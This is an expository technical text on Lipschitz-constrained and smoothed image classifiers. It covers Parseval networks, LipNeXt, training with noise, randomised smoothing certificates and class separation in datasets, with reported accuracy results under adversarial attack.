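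### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues tried to keep $\Lambda$ small by controlling each layer's Lipschitz constant during training. They called the result a Parseval network, after Parseval tight frames, which generalise orthogonal matrices to matrices that aren't square. If each hidden layer has a constant of at most 1, so does any chain of them, and the product of their constants doesn't grow with depth.

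For an ordinary layer, the aim is a weight matrix $W$ whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so that $WW^\top = I$. All the singular values of such a matrix (its stretch factors along its principal directions) equal 1, so its spectral norm, the largest singular value, is also 1. Rows of length 1 don't guarantee this unless they are also perpendicular. For example, a matrix with two identical rows $(1, 0)$ turns the vector $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, so its spectral norm is $\sqrt2$.

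An ordinary training step destroys this property, so a correction follows each one:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\,WW^\top W .$$

The correction is one gradient step on a penalty for the distance between $WW^\top$ and $I$. It changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $(1+\beta)\sigma - \beta\sigma^3$, which raises values slightly below 1, lowers values slightly above 1 and leaves 1 unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. Cisse and colleagues used $\beta = 0.0003$ on the CIFAR datasets. At that setting one correction moves 0.8 only to 0.80009, so they relied on many repetitions. In large fully connected layers they saved time by correcting a random 30% of the rows at each step. The singular values of their trained networks clustered tightly around 1, while those of ordinary networks were widely spread.

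The output of a convolutional layer also has to be scaled down. For example, a one-dimensional filter three positions wide uses each input value up to three times, which can triple the squared length, so the layer's output is divided by $\sqrt3$. In an ordinary residual block, the sum $x + h(x)$ can have a constant of 2 even if the inner layers $h$ have a constant of 1, and twelve such blocks in a row could reach $2^{12}$, or 4,096. A Parseval block instead computes the convex combination $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so its constant is at most $\alpha + (1-\alpha) = 1$. The network learns $\alpha$, and after each update the training algorithm moves the two coefficients back to the nearest non-negative pair that sums to 1. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay, so the constant of the whole network can still differ from 1.

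Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction the gradient predicts a higher loss. They measured its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$. At a ratio of 40 the perturbation has 1% of the length of the image, and at 33 about 2.2%. On CIFAR-100 they report these accuracies, in per cent:

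| Network | No attack | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 79.23 | 67.06 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 80.19 | 73.41 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval network was more accurate than the ordinary network at every attack strength, by almost 11 points at a ratio of 40, and it lost no accuracy on clean images. With adversarial training, it was 12 points less accurate at the highest strength. A variant with near-orthogonal weights but ordinary residual sums was also less accurate than the ordinary network under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, at 61.38% against 67.21%.

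By current standards this is weak evidence of robustness. A single gradient step often misses perturbations that a search in many small steps finds. The attack also limits the perturbation's maximum norm, while the training controls Euclidean stretching. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks, and found that several were much less robust than reported. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%, and to 7.4% when one of the attacks used more starting points. Cisse and colleagues gave no certified radii that would settle how robust their own networks are.

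### Exact constraints and LipNeXt

Parseval training only pulls the weights towards orthogonality, so the constant of the finished network isn't known exactly. Later designs made the constraint exact, many by training a free matrix $\theta$ and computing the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. Orthogonal layers also address the looseness described in the previous section. An orthogonal matrix preserves length in every direction, so no layer can undo the stretching of another, and the product of norms comes close to the true constant. However, evaluating such formulas in every layer at every training step takes a lot of computation, and most of these networks stayed small.

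Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, published a design that grows to two billion parameters. It has no free matrix, because the training algorithm changes the orthogonal weights directly. An ordinary update adds a small matrix to the weights $X$ and breaks orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies instead:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A .$$

In two dimensions, $A$ contains a single number $t$ and $\exp(A)$ is a rotation by the angle $t$. Multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation keeps it orthogonal, so the weights stay in the permitted set. Computing the exponential is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which $I + A + \tfrac12A^2$ is close enough. For $t = 0.03$, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors add up over thousands of steps, so the algorithm resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the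 data.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring positions in the image, it shifts some of the features one position left, right, up or down, with wrap-around at the edges, and leaves the others in place. This preserves all distances because it only reorders numbers. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately, moves one position at a time and wraps around at the edges, it preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution can therefore only shift the features and possibly flip their sign. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels, so different combinations of features move in each layer.

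The non-linear step takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at the kink, whereas the ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and maps them all to 0. The final step computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Even with this constant, margins close to zero would certify only tiny radii, so the training loss encourages margins large enough to certify a chosen radius. One pass through the network then gives both the prediction and its certified radius.

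Hu and colleagues report the following results for their largest networks, in per cent. The radii are Euclidean, for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – |
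| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

Most of these certified accuracies exceeded those of the earlier Lipschitz networks in their comparison, but by varying margins. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 108/255 without generated images, where two earlier networks certified 49.0% and 47.1%, though with clean accuracies of only 71.6% and 73.3%. On ImageNet at radius 1, a customary radius for randomised smoothing, the earlier network certified 14.2% with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, the best earlier network, BRONet, certified 37.6% with 86 million parameters, or 40.7% when it also trained on generated images. LipNeXt, which used no generated images on ImageNet, beat the 40.7% by half a point with a network more than twenty times as large as BRONet.

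Size did help LipNeXt networks on 400 ImageNet classes. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 features raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped only up to a point, and accuracy was about the same at 64 layers (26.9%) as at 128 (26.8%). On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the network with 256 million parameters had slightly lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 than one with 64 million (43.3% against 45.9%). Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

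A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. If an adversary spreads a perturbation of that length evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each value changes by 0.65 of a level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The standard RobustBench attack on CIFAR-10 may change every value by up to 8 levels, giving a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the radius. LipNeXt's certificates are proofs, but they cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks researchers usually use to compare defences. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is also well below that of ordinary networks, as a later section discusses.

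The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. According to Brau and colleagues, a formal check by Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of an earlier certified design, GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. A common estimate of spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate but trains with low-precision numbers, and Brau and colleagues note that its constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

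Later in 2026, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen went back to a looser constraint in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They split the classifier into a network that computes features and a rule that assigns each input to the class of the nearest prototype, a stored example. If moving the features by less than $\epsilon$ cannot change the rule's decision, and the network has Lipschitz constant $L$ around the input, then a perturbation shorter than $\epsilon/L$ cannot change the decision either, because it moves the features by less than $\epsilon$.

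To keep $L$ small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever the features move too far. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, a many-step attack, with perturbations of size 0.20, where the unconstrained models almost completely failed. This method takes less computation than an exact constraint, but random noise can miss the steepest directions, so the constraint may fail between samples. The robustness is therefore empirical, and the method can't replace LipNeXt's certificates.

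### Are robust networks smoother?

The networks that resist attacks best in practice mostly come from adversarial training, which doesn't constrain the Lipschitz constant. Croce and colleagues used their collection to check whether such networks are smooth anyway. They took networks with the same 28-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 256 images, they searched within 8/255 of the image, in the maximum norm, for the two points with the largest ratio of output difference to distance. The average of these ratios estimates the local Lipschitz constant from below. They repeated the search on the output of each intermediate layer.

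The network with ordinary training was the least smooth at every layer. The two most robust networks were the smoothest at the last layer, but in the middle layers they were less smooth than all the other robust networks. Croce and colleagues suggest that the activation function may be responsible, since these two used Swish, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. When they rescaled each layer's output to length 1, so that only its direction counted, the smoothness of all the robust networks was within the same order of magnitude. The certificate concerns the map from the input to the scores, so a steep middle layer doesn't weaken it if later layers compensate.

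This correlation does not prove that smoothness caused the robustness. Adversarial training can lower the worst loss near each training image by keeping the scores from changing much there, so it could produce both properties, along with others that matter, such as larger margins. Some correlation is also almost built in, because both properties are measured by searching for harmful changes within the same small region. The scale of the scores matters too, since scaling them down lowers the Lipschitz constant of the output without making the network any harder to fool. Croce and colleagues found most of these robust networks underconfident, meaning that their scores were too close together for their actual accuracy.

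A better test changes the smoothness directly and keeps the rest of the training the same. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) limited the spectral norm of each layer in 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 1, accuracy on adversarial examples made for separately trained networks rose from 16.1% to 26.2%, and individual networks became more robust as the limit got stricter. This supports a causal effect, although attacks made for another network are weaker than attacks made for the network under test. The effect nearly vanished when the limit was combined with adversarial training. In ensembles of three adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack changed from 60.1% to 60.9%, which is less than the variation between runs.

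### Smooth members in an ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the others. To test this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues took images that two networks both classified correctly, built perturbations that fooled one network, and counted how many also fooled the other. With stricter limits on the layer norms, each network was harder to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one network were more likely to fool the others.

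Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues motivate this with an inequality. If the losses of two networks $F$ and $G$ both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ with respect to the input, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes each loss by at most $L\epsilon$. The gap between the two expected losses can therefore grow by at most $2L\epsilon$, so smoother networks that perform alike on clean images must also perform alike on attacked ones. This doesn't imply that successful attacks transfer, because the networks could perform alike by both withstanding the attack. The researchers call the link a conjecture. They also suggest a second mechanism, in which limits on the weights leave networks less room to differ and so make their decision boundaries more similar.

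The smoother ensembles were still the more robust ones. The results for ensembles of different sizes, in per cent accuracy under attacks made for other networks, were:

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Layer norms limited to 1 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Limited norms plus LOTOS | – | 32.2 | 45.1 |

Adding members helped the ordinary ensembles about as little as the smooth ones, so the table alone doesn't show that smoothness removed a benefit that ordinary ensembles have. The ensembles in the last row, trained with LOTOS, gained much more, with nine networks scoring almost 13 points higher than three. LOTOS adds a training penalty that discourages corresponding layers of different networks from responding strongly to the same directions. Each network becomes slightly easier to fool than with limited norms alone,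 but fewer perturbations fool several networks at once.

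## What does robustness to random noise have to do with smoothness?

Robustness to random noise depends on how far a network's output moves on average, while adversarial robustness depends on how far it moves in the worst direction. A network whose Lipschitz constant is small relative to its margins has both. But a network can classify noisy images well and still misclassify images under adversarial perturbations dozens of times smaller than the noise. Noise helps against these perturbations mainly through training with it, which flattens the network around the training examples, and through averaging a classifier's predictions over it, which produces a new classifier with a known Lipschitz constant.

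### Training with noise

Adding random noise to the training inputs makes it harder for a network to fit individual examples too closely. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small noise does to a squared loss. Take a network with one output $f(x)$ and a target $t$, and add noise $\xi$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise,

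$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi^\top \nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\,\xi^\top H(x)\,\xi ,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Now subtract $t$, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of $\xi$ average to zero. The product $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ if $i=j$ and to zero otherwise. To order $\sigma^2$ this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-t)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}(x).$$

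If the last term is negligible, training on noisy inputs amounts to training on clean inputs with a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared gradient norm. Penalties on squared derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisers, which explains Bishop's title.

With several outputs, the penalty is $\sigma^2$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. This also equals the sum of the squared stretch factors. For the linear map $A$ from the first section, with stretch factors 3 and 0.5, the sum is $3^2 + 0.5^2 = 9.25$, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 0.0925 to the loss. Because the Frobenius norm includes every stretch factor, it is never smaller than the spectral norm, which is the largest stretch factor. Reducing the Frobenius norm at an input therefore also limits the worst stretch there.

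### The second-derivative term

Short derivations expand $f$ only as far as the slope and so lose the last term, although it is of the same order as the penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret do this and give the remaining error as order $\sigma^4$. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let $f(x) = x^2$, and take the input 0 with target 1. The slope there is zero, so the penalty is zero too. But the average noisy loss is

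$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi^2-1)^2\big] = 1 - 2\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4 ,$$

which for $\sigma = 0.1$ is about 0.98. Noise lowers the loss here because it can only move the output towards the target. The term can be negative without limit, so Bishop considered it unsuitable as part of a training penalty. (His printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on this term, which makes no difference to his conclusion.)

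Bishop's justification for dropping the last term applies at the minimum of the loss, and assumes that data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to represent the best possible function. Without noise, the squared loss is lowest when $f(x)$ equals the average target for inputs at $x$, and small noise shifts this best output only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. If we average the last term over the targets at $x$, the factor $f(x)-t$ becomes the difference between the output and the average target, which is of order $\sigma^2$. The term already has a factor of $\sigma^2$, so it is of order $\sigma^4$ overall. Individual errors may still be large, for example when the targets are noisy, as long as they cancel on average. The argument doesn't cover a network that is too small to fit the data or still training.

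All second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero away from the kinks, but this gives an easier justification only if the noise never carries an input across a kink. Gaussian noise can always do so, because it has no maximum size. Srinivas and Fleuret rely on the zero second derivatives when they call the approximation error exactly zero for piecewise linear networks. For a single ReLU with its input exactly at the kink and a target of 1, the average noisy loss is about $1 - 0.8\,\sigma + 0.5\,\sigma^2$, so the noise has an effect of order $\sigma$, which is larger than the penalty. If the inputs are spread out around the kink, the crossings contribute at order $\sigma^2$ on average, as ordinary curvature would. A ReLU network therefore also needs prediction errors that cancel on average near its kinks.

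Bishop made the same calculation for the log-loss. With two classes, and written in terms of the score difference $s$ and the predicted probability $p$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s\|^2 .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Training with small noise therefore does little to flatten the network's scores around examples it already classifies with confidence.

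### Penalising the Jacobian directly

One can also add the penalty to the loss and leave the inputs clean, as Drucker and Le Cun proposed in 1992. Srinivas and Fleuret tested this Jacobian-norm penalty on VGG-9, a 9-layer convolutional network, with the images of CIFAR-100. The full Jacobian takes a lot of computation, so they approximated it by the gradient of a single output, normally the one for the correct class. They then added Gaussian noise to the test images, after normalising the pixel values, and measured accuracy in per cent:

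| Training | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.78 | 61.90 | 47.53 | 29.63 | 17.69 |
| Penalty, strength 0.1 | 65.62 | 63.36 | 53.57 | 37.38 | 23.99 |
| Penalty, strength 1 | 63.59 | 62.66 | 57.53 | 47.48 | 35.43 |
| Penalty, strength 10 | 61.37 | 60.78 | 58.28 | 52.82 | 44.96 |
| Weight decay | 66.92 | 60.41 | 39.93 | 23.32 | 13.76 |
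| Dropout | 66.80 | 61.53 | 44.34 | 26.70 | 15.77 |

At the strongest noise, accuracy falls by 47 points without a penalty and by 16 with the strongest penalty. The strongest penalty lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.4 points, while the weakest raises it slightly. Bishop's expansion holds only for small noise, but the benefit of the penalty grows with the noise, so the penalty must have flattened the network out to some distance from the training images.

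Weight decay and dropout gave the best clean accuracy but the worst accuracy in noise of 0.2 or more. Batch normalisation is a likely reason for the weight decay result. These networks normalise the features after every convolution, which cancels any overall shrinking of the convolution's weights, so smaller weights needn't make the function smoother. The result may not carry over to other designs, since Khromov and Singh found that both methods lowered the Lipschitz bound of their networks. Srinivas and Fleuret appear to have trained only one network per setting, and they tested it with random noise, not adversarial attacks.

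### Average and worst case

Let $f(x) = w^\top x$ be a linear function of $d$ inputs, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but it changes the output by only about $\sigma\|w\|$, because the effects of its entries have random signs and largely cancel. An adversarial perturbation of the same length points along $w$, so all its entries change the output in the same direction, and the total change is $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|w\|$. This is $\sqrt d$ times the change from random noise, or about 55 times for a CIFAR image, which has $d = 3072$ values.

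The gap is smaller for networks with several outputs. The squared Frobenius norm of a Jacobian with $k$ rows is at most $k$ times its squared spectral norm, so the worst perturbation still moves a linear network's scores at least $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as far as typical noise of the same length. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 3072$ and $k = 10$, this factor is about 17.5.

This gap is why training with noise doesn't necessarily stop attacks. Suppose $\|w\| = 1$ and an input's output is 0.3 above the threshold at which the predicted class changes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, noise causes an error only if it lowers the output by at least three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 tries. The network already handles noise with a typical length of 5.54 well, but a perturbation of length 0.3 in the right direction changes the predicted class.

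Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that, with high probability, the distance to the decision boundary along a random direction is of the order of $\sqrt d$ times the shortest distance. They also considered an adversary restricted to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The projection of $w$ onto such a subspace has about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the length of $w$, so the adversary needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one. An adversary who can use 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long. Noise that is almost entirely random can therefore still be dangerous if an adversary controls a small part of it.

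Their proof covers linear classifiers and non-linear ones whose decision boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat. To check whether the boundaries of trained networks are flat enough, Fawzi and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. When they confined perturbations to a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, the shortest one that changed the label was on average 10.4 to 11 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, against a prediction of 10. For an ImageNet photograph, though, that subspace has about 1,500 dimensions, while purely random noise has a single direction ($m = 1$). The flatness condition gets stricter as $m$ falls, so these measurements support the $\sqrt d$ factor for purely random noise less directly.

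### Error rates in noise and under attack

If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$. As Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, set out, a linear classifier with error rate $\mu$ in noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around an image has its nearest error at distance

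$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The error rate would have to fall to about 3 in ten million for the nearest error to be 0.5 away. Training on a few hundred noisy copies of each image would almost never include such an error.

Trained networks behaved much like this. For each image, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies with the distance to the nearest error that a many-step attack could find. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. For most images, the two measurements were related much as they would be for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with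 errors further away than its noise tolerance predicted.

But the prediction can be badly wrong for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodles.

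If the boundary is not flat, the error rate in noise is a poor measure of how far the clean image is from the nearest error. Suppose a classifier errs only at points more than 5.71 away from a CIFAR image. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies land that far out, so the error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error is 5.71 away instead of the 0.23 for a flat boundary. Conversely, noisy copies would almost never land in a tiny ball of errors right next to the image. Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier, to the noisy copies. It implies that if the error rate $\mu$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. In the example above, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the image and so only about 0.17 from an error.

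Ford and colleagues found that training with noise improved robustness to attacks, but less than adversarial training did. The networks also still made many errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained with $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Under the linear formula, an error rate this high implies that many images have adversarial examples very close to them.

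Adversarial training and training with noise both made networks much worse at recognising low-contrast images. At the strongest contrast reduction, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and one trained with noise of 0.1 19.4%. Smoothness may be part of the reason, because reducing contrast brings images closer together and a smooth network has to give similar scores to images that are close.

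Adversarial training usually improves accuracy in noise as well, but on MNIST an adversarially trained network was only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes, but strong noise pushes many pixels across the rounding threshold. Training a network to resist small perturbations in the maximum norm can therefore make it less robust to noise.

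Even so, Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on noisy images as a quick check. Several published defences for ImageNet, such as compressing or randomly resizing the image, had not improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They had only made gradients useless to the attacker, and stronger attacks later broke them.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise gives a provable guarantee against attacks if one also adds it to the input when classifying. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with a classifier $g$, which predicts the class that $f$ chooses most often for noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. proved the first guarantees for $g$, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible one.

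Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that $f$ assigns $x+\xi$ to class $c$. The prediction of $f$ jumps at a decision boundary, but $p_c$ changes gradually, because moving $x$ only slides the bell curve of the noise across the fixed regions of $f$. To bound the rate of change, let $h(z)$ be 1 where $f$ predicts $c$ and 0 elsewhere. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use an identity known as Stein's lemma:

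$$\nabla p_c(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,h(x+\xi)\big].$$

There is no derivative of $h$ on the right-hand side, so it doesn't matter how abruptly $f$ changes. The slope of $p_c$ along a direction $u$ of length 1 is the average of $(u^\top\xi)\,h(x+\xi)$, divided by $\sigma^2$. It is largest if $h$ equals 1 wherever $u^\top\xi$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The positive half of a Gaussian variable contributes $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ to such an average, and therefore

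$$\|\nabla p_c(x)\| \le \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sigma}.$$

Averaging over noise gives $p_c$ a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.4/\sigma$ for any classifier $f$. The same proof works for any function with values between 0 and 1, and for other bounded functions the bound grows in proportion to their range. The scale of the scores doesn't affect the bound on $p_c$, because probabilities have a fixed scale.

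Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that $f$ assigns noisy copies of an image to class $A$ with probability 0.9 and to the runner-up $B$ with probability 0.1. Each probability then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8, so the gap of 0.8 can shrink by at most 1.6 per unit of distance. This is the margin certificate of the previous section again, and it gives a radius of 0.50. Cohen and colleagues note that a sharper bound holds for $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. The gap between $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so the certified radius is

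$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

In the example, $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. The worst case is a classifier $f$ with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. With two classes, the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated for a linear classifier with error rate $1-p_A$. For an ordinary network, this distance is an estimate that can be too large or too small, but for the smoothed classifier, no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. If $f$ is linear and has two classes, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

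The guarantee covers only $g$. The original network $f$ can remain as steep and as easy to fool as before, because its errors near the image don't change the vote if they take up little enough space.

### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so one estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of each image. The certificate then holds with high probability instead of certainty, and the number of copies limits the certified radius. If 1,000 copies all receive the same class, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which with two classes allows a radius of at most $2.46\,\sigma$. With 100,000 copies the limit is $3.81\,\sigma$, which is only about 55% larger for a hundred times the computation.

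More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

An ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a Euclidean length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above. The network $f$ has to recognise images through this noise, which is why it is normally trained on noisy images. Larger images help, because averaging over neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise while the shapes remain visible. The radii are also Euclidean lengths, and an attack that changes every value by 8 levels out of 255 has a length of about 12, four times the largest radius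 in the table.

Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy by training $f$ differently. At each training step, they looked for a perturbation that lowers the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies of the image, then trained $f$ on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This perturbation targets the smoothed classifier. Ordinary adversarial training, which targets $f$ itself, led to noticeably weaker certificates. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, or to 63% with additional training data.

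Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey still covers randomised smoothing as a standard certification method, and even its 2019 results compare well with those of recent Lipschitz networks. At radius 1 on ImageNet, the smoothed 50-layer network of Cohen and colleagues has higher certified accuracy (37% against 22.4%) and clean accuracy (57% against 41.0%) than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. But LipNeXt needs only one pass per certificate, and its guarantee doesn't depend on random samples.

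## How smooth can an accurate network be?

In the standard image datasets, images of different classes lie so far apart that a smooth classifier with no errors should exist. Trained networks are far from being both this smooth and this accurate. Some designs keep the Lipschitz constant small in a way that also rules out useful functions, and robustly trained networks do far worse on new images than on their training images. Noisy labels add a mathematical limit, because a network that fits the noise must be either steep or very large.

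### How far apart are the classes?

Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that some classifier then labels every image correctly and withstands every perturbation smaller than $r$. Let $\mathcal{X}_i$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and let

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)$$

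be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them, divided by $r$. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest $f_i$. Moving $x$ by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_j$ is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves $f_y$ below 1 and every other $f_j$ above 1, so the prediction stays the same.

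Yang and colleagues also measured these distances in the maximum norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
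| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The theorem applies to an attack if the classes are more than twice the attack size apart. All four datasets meet this condition, except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

Tsipras and colleagues argued earlier that accuracy and robustness may be incompatible. They constructed a distribution on which every accurate classifier is easy to fool. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap, and that the proof covers only perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages. They conclude that the image datasets themselves do not force a trade-off.

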